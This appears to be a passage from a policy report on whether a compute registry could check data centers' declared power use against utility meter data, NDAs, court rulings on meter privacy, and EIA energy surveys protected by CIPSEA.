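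The campus would make up only 15 percent of the total if the total were 300 ÷ 0.15 = 2,000 megawatts, with other customers using 1,700. The commission tells utilities to add bordering zip codes until a group passes. If each added zip code also had 60 megawatts of industrial demand, the utility would have to add 28 of them, and the published figure would cover a whole region without showing where the campus was.

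Local governments can request somewhat more detailed data for public purposes, under looser limits for totals and stricter limits for individual records without names. The last column shows how much the other customers in a group must use on average before the group can include the campus.

| Type of data | Minimum customers | Largest share | Other demand needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total, commercial or industrial | 15 | 15% | 1,700 MW |
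| Total for a local government, commercial | 15 | 20% | 1,200 MW |
| Total for a local government, industrial | 5 | 25% | 900 MW |
| Individual records without names, for a local government | 100 | 10% | 2,700 MW |

The commission also bars overlapping requests from the same requester. Otherwise, a city could ask for the total for 16 customers, then the total for 15 of them, and subtract to find the remaining customer's figure.

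The rule for published totals can fail to hide a company's demand because it limits the share of each account, not each owner. If the campus had six buildings with separate 50-megawatt accounts, each would make up 13.9 percent of the 360 megawatts, and the zip code's total would pass. The utility would then publish a total that was mostly one company's demand.

A registry could do little with these totals because it needs figures for named sites. The aggregation rules would affect it mainly if it published its own statistics. Many counties have only one or two large clusters, so a table of computing capacity by county would reveal individual clusters in the same way.

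### What the Fourth Amendment adds

Even if a statute lets an agency obtain meter data, a customer can argue that the agency's demand is an unconstitutional search. The government usually answers with the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialed telephone numbers. As Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) recounts, the Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. This reasoning fits a utility's billing records well. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted that police could obtain a home's ordinary meter readings from the utility without a warrant.

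The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained a suspect's past locations from his cell phone company, and the court held that this was a search even though the company kept the records. It reasoned that the records gave a detailed picture of a person's movements and that people can't realistically give up their phones to avoid creating them.

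Two months later, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to electricity in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville had won $11 million in federal money to modernize its grid. It was replacing residential meters that recorded one total a month with smart meters that recorded usage every 15 minutes. The city kept the readings for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. A citizens' group sued, arguing that the data showed when people slept, ate and went out.

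The Seventh Circuit agreed that collecting the data was a search. Appliances draw power in distinctive patterns, so an analyst can often work out which ones a household has and when it uses them. The court considered smart-meter data at least as revealing as the thermal images in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which police used to detect the heat of a cannabis grower's lamps.

Naperville invoked the third-party doctrine. The court found no third party, since the city's own utility collected the readings. It also doubted that the doctrine would apply even if there had been one, because people who need electricity at home do not meaningfully choose to share the data.

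The court nevertheless allowed the collection as a reasonable search. Utility employees, not police, gathered and reviewed the readings, and they did not intend to prosecute anyone. Nobody had to enter a home, and the city had promised to require a warrant or court order before sharing the data. The court weighed the intrusion on privacy against considerable benefits, including faster repairs after outages and prices that encourage people to use less power at peak times. It warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often, or if police or city officials outside the utility could get them more easily.

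The Supreme Court went further than *Carpenter* on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained about two hours of a man's location data from Google. The government argued that he had chosen to turn on the feature that recorded it. The court held, six to three, that obtaining the data was still a search despite the third-party doctrine, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. The court did not decide whether the search was reasonable. NC Criminal Law's legal blog post *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information generally.

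A data center would still have trouble using these cases, which concern people's movements and private lives at home. A campus's readings might reveal when a company is training a model, which is commercially sensitive but not intimate. Companies have Fourth Amendment rights too, but courts give business premises less protection than homes. A company that negotiates a contract for 300 megawatts, including how the utility will meter its power, also has more choice than a Naperville resident did. And a registry could work with one peak figure a month, which is closer to the old meter readings in *McIntyre* than to a reading every 15 minutes.

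The property argument may be more promising for companies. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the majority's reasoning, would have treated the location data as the man's own "papers and effects", even though Google held it. A Texas data center could point out that it owns its meter data under state law. But only Gorsuch took this approach, and even a search of someone's papers is lawful if it is reasonable.

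The registry could not simply cite *Naperville* as approval, either. The court relied on the fact that the data was not being collected by an outside agency or to penalize anyone, whereas the registry would be an outside agency collecting data partly to penalize false declarations. The registry could better argue that a limited demand for business records, made under a statute, is reasonable. How much review such a demand needs depends on the legal route used, such as a subpoena.

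### The Sacramento case

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility, gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity for about a decade. The police were looking for people growing cannabis indoors under powerful lamps. An Asian American community group and a customer sued in September 2022. According to KPBS (2022), the lawsuit alleged that SMUD disclosed homes using more than 3,000 kilowatt-hours a month, when a typical household might use less than 1,500. SMUD denied wrongdoing and said state law allowed and sometimes required it to share the data.

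To make each list, SMUD searched the records of every customer in a zip code. All 650,000 of its customers were subject to these searches, and police received data on tens of thousands, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026). The foundation (EFF) is a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. One plaintiff, Alfonso Nguyen, says in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* that sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. On the second visit, he says, they told him his electricity use was too high and accused him of growing marijuana, which he had never done. EFF also says that owners of Asian descent received more than 85 percent of the city's fines for illegal growing, which came to nearly $100 million in two years.

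The case depended on section 8381, the privacy law for publicly owned utilities, and on an exception in California's public records law. The exception lets a utility give customer data to a law enforcement agency for an "ongoing investigation". SMUD had printed those words on a form for police. In November 2025, the court found that SMUD knew the police requests were not part of any investigation beyond the city's general interest in enforcing its cannabis laws. The court also did not accept SMUD's arguments that it owned the data, that customers had consented, or that it had a First Amendment right to search its own records.

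On January 8, Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had broken section 8381 by answering requests that were made on the preprinted form and covered whole zip codes on a regular cycle. But the court rejected the plaintiffs' claim under the California Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, ruled for the city and its police chief, and found that the community group had no standing to sue.

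Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) requires SMUD to stop giving police zip-code data under that exception when there is no ongoing investigation. It imposes no fine, but the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for about $2.09 million in fees, which would be a substantial cost for a utility to risk. SMUD said it would "happily comply" and does not appear to have appealed. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but EFF says no court had interpreted section 8381 before, so other utilities' lawyers will probably read this one closely.

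For a registry, checking a named site is the easier case. Suppose an operator declares an IT load of 50 megawatts, but its building permits suggest 300. An official who asks the utility for that site's peak demand has a specific reason to doubt the declaration, so the request is much more like an investigation than SMUD's routine lists were. But the exception in the Sacramento case applies only to law enforcement agencies, and a registry might not be one. The same public records law has a separate provision for government agencies that need customer data for their official duties. A registry with a duty to verify declarations could try to use it, but SMUD's attempt to rely on the law's other provisions failed.

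Finding operators that have declared nothing is harder, because the registry does not know which sites to ask about. It would have to ask each utility for every customer above some threshold, which is how SMUD made its lists. This would intrude on privacy much less than SMUD's lists did. A steady load of 50 megawatts uses 36 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, 12,000 times the level in the Sacramento lawsuit, so a search at that threshold would return a short list of large businesses and no homes. But the Sacramento ruling depended on whether there was an investigation, and SMUD would not have complied with section 8381 just by choosing a higher threshold. A registry that wanted such lists would therefore do better with a law requiring utilities to report every customer above a stated size. The law would then require the disclosure, so the utility would not have to claim that each customer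 was under investigation.

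## Can a nondisclosure agreement keep power records from a regulator?

California's privacy rules protect a data center's meter readings whether or not anyone has signed a contract. Many developers also ask utilities and local governments to sign NDAs promising not to reveal what they learn about a project. An NDA cannot override a statute or a valid subpoena, so a compute registry with the power to demand a record could get it despite the NDA. Without that power, the registry would often be refused, and it might not know which company to ask about.

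### Three promises of secrecy

A developer's first NDA is often with the utility. It typically covers the developer's identity and everything in its request for power. It may bind both companies, because the utility sometimes shares details of its grid. These agreements usually last a few years, or until the two companies sign a fuller contract. Outsiders seldom see them, because state open-records laws generally don't apply to investor-owned utilities.

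The developer signs separate NDAs with local governments and state development agencies while negotiating over land, taxes, water and zoning. Officials sometimes sign personally. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs about a campus planned by the developer Applied Digital. The state has since announced that the campus will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase.

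NDAs can be worded very broadly. Development Docket (2026) reports that agreements in Virginia prohibited localities from sharing "business plans" and "non-public information." A site's expected power demand would plausibly fall under both phrases, as would its water use and land price. Some local NDAs also last for years. Ashley Grimm, a county commissioner in Minnesota, testified that NDAs with Google gave the company up to five years to lobby for a project without the public present, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*.

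The third promise is a confidentiality clause in the electric service agreement between the utility and the customer. The clause typically covers the price, the contracted capacity and whatever the utility learns about the customer's operations. It usually lasts as long as the contract, and often for some years afterward. It has to let the utility file the contract with the state commission where the law requires it. The commission's rules and protective orders then determine who else can read the filed copy.

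A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) binds only those who agree to it. A county's NDA does not stop the utility from answering a registry's questions, and a developer that releases the county from its NDA does not also release the utility from any NDA the utility has signed.

### Code names and shell companies

A developer that wants to stay anonymous gives the project a code name and often creates a limited liability company (LLC) for the site. The LLC buys the land, applies for permits and signs the power contract, while local officials use the code name in agendas and letters. The NDA forbids the officials to reveal which company is using either name. Companies also use LLCs to protect the rest of the business from one project's debts, so an unfamiliar name on a power contract does not by itself suggest that a company is hiding its identity.

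In Hermantown, Minnesota, "Project Loon" had been moving forward since 2023, but residents learned only in September 2025 that it was a large data center. According to Minnesota Women's Press, the *Star Tribune* later identified it as a Google project. The state commission's list of power contracts names Harmony Group, LLC as the Hermantown customer. A registry official would have had to connect Project Loon in the city's records, Harmony Group in the commission's list, and Google on the declaration. The address would probably be the best link, because land records and the request for power both need one.

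Utilities sometimes have to find out who owns or controls an LLC. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) bars utilities from knowingly serving a customer of 50 megawatts or more that is headquartered in a "foreign country of concern" or is owned or controlled by such a country's government. The act presumes that anyone with 25 percent of a company's votes or profits controls it. To comply, a utility will presumably ask large customers who owns them, so its files may contain a name that a county has promised not to reveal.

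Most of Pennsylvania's data-center proposals are speculative and have no identified end user, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026). Even if a utility told the registry everything it knew about such a project, the registry would not learn who would own the chips.

### How common are these agreements?

The best count comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center. Their results, published in April 2025, showed that 25 of the 31 localities (81 percent) had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Students working with Bonds also obtained the signed agreements from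 Fredericksburg and five counties, but FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that another county was "largely unresponsive".

The figure counts localities, so a county with ten NDAs appears once. Michigan Public describes it as 25 of 31 projects, which would be a different and probably harder count to make. The figure doesn't show how many of the agreements covered power demand, and the requests could not cover NDAs held only by investor-owned utilities.

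Evidence from other states is less complete. Reporters in Louisiana used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, but these covered many types of projects. In Wisconsin, NDAs had concealed four of seven major data centers, including the one in Beaver Dam. Alliant Energy later had to refile its power contract for that data center with fewer redactions. Some Wisconsin officials knew of projects more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

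### The exception for disclosure required by law

For a registry, the most important term in most commercial NDAs is the exception that typically lets a utility disclose confidential information when a statute, regulation, subpoena or court order requires it. Unless the law forbids it, the utility must first notify the developer so that the developer can contest the demand. The utility may disclose only what the law requires, and it must ask the agency to keep the material confidential or help the developer seek a protective order. Utah's rule on sealed contracts and PJM's Operating Agreement have similar terms.

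If a registry with statutory authority ordered a utility to report the contracted capacity of a 300-megawatt campus for each of its first five years, the utility would notify the customer, allow time for an objection and then send the five figures, marked as confidential. It would leave out the price, because the order did not ask for it. The registry would get the information it needed without the utility breaching its nondisclosure agreement with the customer.

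Whether an NDA can block disclosure depends on whether the law requires the disclosure. If a statute only permits the registry to request data, a utility that answers may breach its contract. Some NDAs also allow disclosure to any regulator with authority over the utility, even without a formal demand. A state commission would qualify, but a new federal registry might not.

Even an NDA with no exceptions could not block a valid legal demand. A contract binds its parties, and the government is not one of them, so two companies cannot use one to exempt themselves from a reporting law. Courts also refuse to enforce promises to break the law, so a developer that sued its utility for obeying a subpoena would almost certainly lose. Nor does an NDA between two businesses create a legal privilege like the one that lets people withhold communications with their lawyers. The developer could still argue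 that the agency lacked the power to make the demand or had asked for too much. It could also ask a court to limit who sees the record.

Congress can remove any remaining doubt by addressing NDAs directly, as Senator Warner's disclosure bill, S. 5054, would do.

Public bodies have less freedom than private utilities to promise secrecy, because open-records laws determine much of what they must release. A county can't make a public record secret by signing a contract. In Florida, Senator Bryan Avila raised "potential constitutional questions" about how these NDAs fit with the public's right to records, according to the Miami Herald's *How Florida aims to protect consumers from data centers. See the details*.

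### What an NDA can still do

An NDA matters most before anyone makes a legal demand. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a campus drawing a steady 300 megawatts pays its utility about $158 million a year. A utility that volunteers the campus's figures risks a lawsuit from one of its largest customers, but faces no penalty for refusing to share them. Most utility lawyers would advise it to wait for a subpoena or a statute.

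Notice and any objection take time after a demand is made. A delay of a few weeks would not matter much for contracted capacity, which usually changes once a year. A long court fight could matter more, because a campus that adds 60 megawatts a year might be noticeably larger by the time the registry received the figure. The registry could reduce the effect of delays by requesting the whole schedule of future capacity at once.

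Suppliers also withhold usage figures from people who have no power to compel disclosure. Google bought 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, apparently for a data center, and in September 2025 the local water authority approved two agreements to supply the site. When the *Roanoke Rambler*, a local news outlet, asked for the contracts, the authority redacted the amount of water the site would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). Reporters still knew that the agreements existed and which number was missing.

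Officials cannot ask about a project they have never heard of. State officials in Louisiana signed some of the NDAs for the Applied Digital campus in December 2024, about 17 months before the state announced the project in May 2026. The agreements barred the release of information to the public. Depending on their exact wording, they may also have barred officials from alerting a federal agency, but even if they did not, many officials would have kept quiet to be safe.

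### Why developers want secrecy, and what critics answer

Developers usually justify NDAs on grounds of price and competition. A landowner who learns the buyer is Google may ask for more money, and a rival developer may try to secure the same site or grid capacity first. Industry groups in Wisconsin argue that NDAs are important early in a proposal, when the deal may still fall through.

Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, said in a Gulf States Newsroom story that Michigan Public republished that her agency could not do its work without NDAs, because companies would not share their plans. She also argued that NDAs make government more open in one sense, because companies let more officials into the discussions when NDAs are in place.

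Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gave a different reason. His company is publicly traded, and news of a large campus could move its share price. He said an NDA protects officials from breaking insider-trading rules they may not understand. But he would like to stop using NDAs "because it just feels sneaky to people".

Critics reply that secrecy mainly helps the developer bargain. David Cuillier, who studies public records at the University of Florida, argues that controlling information gives developers an advantage while they look for the best deal. A county that cannot find out what its neighbor offered may give away more than it needs to. Deanna Noël, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, objects that residents often learn of a project only after the developer has its permits and subsidies, when it is too late to influence the decision.

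West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, approved a $10 billion data center without NDAs. It posted the power and water agreements, land appraisals, and final contract online. The parish president, Kenny Havard, accepts NDAs for proprietary information but not for land sales or tax incentives. This case shows that a very large project can go ahead with these records public, though other developers might not agree to that.

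Developers' reasons for secrecy are strongest before a deal closes. Sellers can't raise the price after the company owns the land, and the campus's existence is no longer inside information once the company has announced it. By the time a site has a working AI cluster, the main commercial secret left is how fast the site will expand. A registry could protect that secret by keeping its figures from the public, although developers could reasonably worry about leaks.

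### State and local limits

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills to restrict data-center NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure by late August 2026, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep the public from getting information about data centers able to use at least 100 megawatts. The Senate passed it 20 to 0 on June 11, and the House passed it 37 to 3 on June 24. LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) records both votes but no signature by the governor.

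On August 18, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro issued an executive order prohibiting the agencies under his control from using NDAs in connection with data-center projects. The order does not address NDAs with local governments, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Pennsylvania executive order establishes state compliance framework* (2026).

New Jersey's bill, S-4304, puts the duty on the developer. It would bar applicants from signing secrecy agreements with public authorities or with the people selling them land, and require them to attest that they signed none in the land deal. An authority could not approve a project whose developer had broken the rule. The state Senate passed the bill on October 29, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026), but it would still need the Assembly's approval and the governor's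 signature.

Business opposition helped defeat several other bills. A Minnesota House committee rejected one in April after the state's Chamber of Commerce testified. Florida's House removed a ban on local NDAs from the state's data-center bill in March. The version that passed still limits secrecy slightly. Florida law lets companies have their expansion plans kept confidential for 12 months without an NDA, and data centers can no longer request the 12-month extension available to other businesses.

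The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026) was unusually specific about power, listing "energy demand and type" and "utility interconnection" among the facts an agency could not agree to keep secret. News From The States (2026) reports that Governor Kelly Armstrong and industry and development groups spoke against the bill. An amended version would have let agencies keep signing NDAs for anything already confidential under state law, which could have included a load figure that qualified as a trade secret. The Senate still rejected the bill 32 to 15 on September 3, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 2406* (2026).

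Some local governments have set their own limits on NDAs. In Pima County, Arizona, NDAs now expire 90 days before a public body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose all the details. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, bars its employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to the AI Now Institute's *NDAs*.

These measures mostly do not cover utilities. The clearest exception is Maryland's SB 853, which would treat public service companies, including electric utilities, as part of the state for the purposes of its ban, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Economic Development Activity*. The bill was scheduled for a committee hearing on March 5, but Debtwire's *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026), which lists acts signed by June 14, does not include it or any other ban on NDAs. Bans on municipal NDAs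 might also cover a city-owned utility. For instance, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4548* (2026) would apply to "any employee of a city", which plausibly includes the staff of a city's electric department.

Even a ban on NDAs that covered every utility would only remove one reason to refuse a registry's request, without requiring the utility to answer. Laws that require reports are more useful, and some states passed them in 2026. Arizona now requires utilities to file quarterly reports with their governing bodies on certain new, very large power users. An Oklahoma law covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more and requires notice to the state's utility regulator within 60 days of a land purchase. A registry could use that notice to learn of a site long before the site drew any power.

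Pennsylvania will collect more of the data a registry needs. By July 1, 2027, data centers there must report their monthly energy use and their average hourly use during peak load, under an existing state law that the governor's order enforces. They must also name the parent company of whoever runs the site or uses at least half of its capacity, which could identify a company behind an LLC. But the operators supply the energy figures themselves, so a registry would still need utility records to check them.

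## Could official energy surveys supply the figures?

In November 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a new annual survey that would ask data centers directly how much power they use and collect much of the information a compute registry would need. But EIA intends to collect the answers under CIPSEA, the statistical-confidentiality law, so the registry could not use any company's answers to check that company's declaration. A reported change to an older EIA form, which utilities fill in, might help the registry more, but it is not yet law.

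### The proposed survey

EIA proposed Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, in a Federal Register notice on November 27. The survey would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and estimates they would take 12,200 hours in total, or nearly nine hours each. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run the first survey later that year.

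The one-megawatt threshold is low enough to include clusters that power records for large loads would miss. One megawatt could run about 1,400 Nvidia H100 chips if nothing else at the site used power. Because the threshold depends on design capacity, a half-empty building would still qualify. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

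EIA has not said whether data centers would have to respond. Voltgrid News found neither a statement on this nor a list of questions in the notice. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets EIA demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption", as Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley pointed out in a March letter published by Warren's office. EIA told the senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, so the final form will probably be mandatory. But EIA presents the new survey as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its main survey in that field has been voluntary for the people who run the buildings.

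The survey would also be slow. Each year's form would cover the year before, so a cluster that started up in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey. An annual total doesn't show the peak, either. Suppose the 300-megawatt campus reports that it used 1,752,000 megawatt-hours at an average PUE of 1.25. Its average draw was then 200 megawatts, and its average IT load was 160. The IT load may have stayed at 160 megawatts all year, or it may have ended the year much higher because the campus added equipment every few months. Design capacity would help to tell these cases apart if EIA asks for the exact figure and not only whether a site exceeds 1 megawatt.

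### The pilot studies

EIA's pilot studies give a clearer idea of the likely questions. On March 25, EIA (2026) announced three pilots covering 196 companies that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. Companies in Texas and Washington state would answer online, while those in the DC area would be interviewed in person. EIA asked each company to report on at least one site.

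Warren and Hawley wrote to EIA the same day asking for a mandatory annual survey. EIA (2026) replied on April 9 that the pilots had to be voluntary because of the type of White House clearance it was using. It planned a second round in at least three more states, to finish by September 30, and then a mandatory survey. As of late November, EIA does not appear to have published results from the pilots.

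The pilot surveys covered annual electricity use, PUE, servers, cooling and on-site generation, though each company received only some of the questions. PUE and on-site generation are the two main facts that a utility's meter cannot measure. A registry with both the survey answers and the meter readings could estimate IT load much better than with either alone.

Getting companies to answer may be difficult. In an earlier EIA pilot, only 9 of 50 data centers responded, according to the Congressional Research Service. According to Maksimov, the government's reliance on voluntary reports from energy companies had already led to mistrust in the 1970s, the decade in which Congress created EIA.

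### Why EIA cannot simply send out the form

In 2024, EIA tried a faster route to find out how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using, and a court stopped it. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires a federal agency to take public comments and then get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it sends the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The act allows a shortcut in some urgent cases, such as when the normal process would probably lead to public harm.

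EIA asked OMB for emergency approval in January 2024, arguing that a rise of about 50 percent in bitcoin's price over three months had encouraged more mining, which could strain the grid in cold weather. OMB approved the request within days, and EIA ordered 82 mining companies to file monthly reports through July.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in federal court in Texas on February 22. EIA had estimated that the form would take half an hour, but Riot said it had already spent more than 40 hours on it. On February 23 the judge temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to show that EIA had no real emergency. EIA settled within about a week, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and start again with a 60-day comment period.

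EIA lost in court because it had skipped a step, and the court did not hold that it lacked the power to survey miners. This time EIA is following the full procedure. After the comment period closes in January, it has to publish a second notice and send the form to OMB, which then has up to 60 days to decide. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the whole process takes months.

A compute registry would face the same procedure, since its declaration form would also be a federal request for information. If the form lacked a valid OMB control number, the Paperwork Reduction Act would protect operators from any penalty for ignoring it. Congress could exempt the registry, but an agency that set one up on its own would have to plan for the delay.

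### What CIPSEA allows

Under CIPSEA, which Congress first passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, the agency promises a company, before it answers, to keep its response confidential and use it only for statistics. The law makes that promise binding. EIA's staff and contractors may use the response only for a "statistical purpose", which means describing or analyzing groups without identifying their members. Any use that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent is nonstatistical. The law's definition of nonstatistical use expressly includes regulation, law enforcement and release under the Freedom of Information Act.

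An employee or contractor who willfully discloses an identifiable response to someone not entitled to it commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

Suppose the operator of the 300-megawatt campus declares an IT load of 50 megawatts to the registry, but its answers to EIA imply 160. An EIA analyst who noticed the difference could ask the company whether its survey answers were right, because accurate answers make better statistics, but could not tell the registry. Even a yes-or-no reply about whether the declaration was accurate would use the survey response against an identifiable company, and so would an informal tip that led the registry to inspect the site.

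The registry could not get around this by citing the older energy laws that require EIA to share company data with other agencies. CIPSEA has a clause specific to EIA that prevents those laws from being used to obtain data EIA collected under the pledge for exclusively statistical purposes. The general statutes on data transfers between agencies do not override CIPSEA either.

One legitimate way a registry could still benefit from the surveys is by asking operators for consent, since CIPSEA allows a response to be disclosed for another purpose if the respondent gives informed consent. An honest operator might agree in order to avoid an inspection. An operator that had understated its size would presumably refuse, though the registry might treat a refusal as a reason to look more closely.

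EIA could also match the registry's declarations against its survey responses itself. The 2018 law that re-enacted CIPSEA directs agencies to make their data available to statistical agencies where practicable, so the registry could give EIA its declarations. EIA could then publish a finding such as "operators in this region declared 20 percent less IT load than they reported to us". The registry would learn how common false declarations were, and so how many inspections to plan, but not which sites to inspect. As with other published totals, the group would have to be large enough to hide its members.

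A more aggressive registry might demand the operator's own copy of the form. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a company's file copies of its Census Bureau reports, holding that the law required the bureau to keep the reports secret but did not protect the company's copies. Congress responded the next year by protecting retained copies of census reports. CIPSEA has no express equivalent, so a registry with subpoena power could plausibly argue that *St. Regis* still applies to copies of EIA forms. Using the survey this way would be unwise, however, because companies would soon learn to give EIA and the registry the same false number.

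### Candor and oversight

That risk is also the main reason for CIPSEA's restriction. A company that expects its answers to reach a regulator has a reason to slant them, or to have its lawyers interpret every question as narrowly as possible. Making the survey mandatory would increase the response rate without ensuring that the answers were true. EIA has little ability to audit 1,400 sites, so the quality of its statistics depends on companies having nothing to gain by misleading it.

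The operator writes both the declaration to the registry and the survey response, so the response is useful as a check only if the operator was more honest with EIA. The reason for that honesty would be the operator's belief that no regulator would see the answer. If Congress opened the responses to the registry, much of the difference between the two figures would probably disappear, and the registry would gain less than expected.

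The objection is that the officials responsible for overseeing data centers would not have access to the best federal data on them. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the survey partly for oversight, and her office's *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026) describes the data as necessary to hold companies accountable, including for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. Under CIPSEA, EIA could publish statistics showing that data centers as a group were using more power than they had promised to supply, but it could not reveal that a particular company had broken its promise.

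This objection is strong for facts that only the operator knows, such as PUE. It is weaker for electricity use, because CIPSEA protects the survey response, not the underlying fact, and the utility has its own measurements. Those measurements would also be more useful than survey responses to a registry that needs to prove that a declaration is false.

The case for confidentiality is also weaker for basic facts about a site. A company has less reason to lie about a site's address or operator, which neighbors and county officials can often check. EIA could collect those facts, and perhaps design capacity, outside CIPSEA, and collect electricity use and PUE under CIPSEA's confidentiality pledge. CIPSEA permits an agency to collect data for nonstatistical purposes if it clearly separates them and tells the public in advance. EIA has not proposed this for Form EIA-872, but supporters of a registry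 can suggest it during the comment period. However, some companies may not trust a form that is only partly confidential.

### EIA forms that other agencies can see

EIA already collects some data without the CIPSEA pledge. On Form EIA-923, for example, some power-plant owners report fuel costs that EIA keeps from the public as commercial secrets. EIA warns them that under the 1974 act it must give company-level data to other federal agencies that ask for the data "for official use", and that those agencies may use it for regulation or law enforcement. If EIA collected data-center figures on the same terms, a federal registry could request a named site's answers and use them to challenge a declaration.

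Form EIA-861, an annual report by electric utilities, is even more open. EIA publishes each utility's sales, revenue and number of customers under the utility's name, broken down by state and by class, such as residential, commercial and industrial. Data centers have no class of their own, so their electricity use is mixed in with that of shops, offices or factories. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, EIA proposed extending the form and nine other electric power surveys for three years, with changes.

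Congress may have just changed that. On December 1, it gave final approval to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Blum (2026) describes the bill as a boost to the AI industry because it cuts red tape for power and infrastructure projects (*Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*). The Senate had passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House vote was 249 to 176, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines, LNG terminals* (2026). As of December 3, the bill was awaiting President Trump's signature.

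商傳媒, citing the legal news site JD Supra, reports that the bill also requires EIA to revise Form EIA-861 to include computing loads. This is less well supported than the bill's passage, because the report is secondhand and gives neither the wording of the provision nor any confidentiality terms. The bill deals mostly with permits and environmental review, but Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) lists a title on electric transmission, and the version proposed by Capito, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, has a section in that title called "Ratepayer protection". A reporting requirement for large computing loads could plausibly fit there.

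The bill's wording would matter a great deal to a registry. If the bill only adds a class for computing customers, each utility would report one total for all its data centers. For a small rural cooperative whose only data center is the 300-megawatt campus, that total would be the campus's own consumption. If the cooperative reported annual sales of 1,752,000 megawatt-hours to the class, anyone could work out that the campus drew 200 megawatts on average. In Northern Virginia, where one utility serves many data centers, the total would reveal almost nothing about any of them.

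If the bill instead requires utilities to list each computing site, the form would come close to providing the independent check a registry needs. The figures would come from the utility's meters rather than the operator, so the operator's honesty would matter less. But an annual sales figure would not show a site's peak demand.

It is also uncertain whether the figures would be public. If Congress left the form's usual terms alone, they probably would be, and the registry could use them without anyone's permission. But data centers would have good reason to object to a public list of each site's consumption, and EIA might respond by protecting the new answers. If EIA withheld them from the public as trade secrets, other federal agencies could still obtain them, but they could not if EIA collected the answers under the CIPSEA pledge.

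### Ireland's meter statistics

Ireland has published figures from data-center meters for years. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) gets readings from ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution grid, and identifies the meters that belong to data centers, so it does not have to ask operators how much electricity they use. The CSO found that data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024. Data centers used almost 7 terawatt-hours that year, an average draw of about 800 megawatts.

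These figures are harder to dispute than survey answers, and nobody can lower them by declining to respond. Like any utility's readings, they leave out power that a site generates for itself. The CSO also has to decide which customers count as data centers, and EIA would have to do the same if it added computing loads to Form EIA-861.

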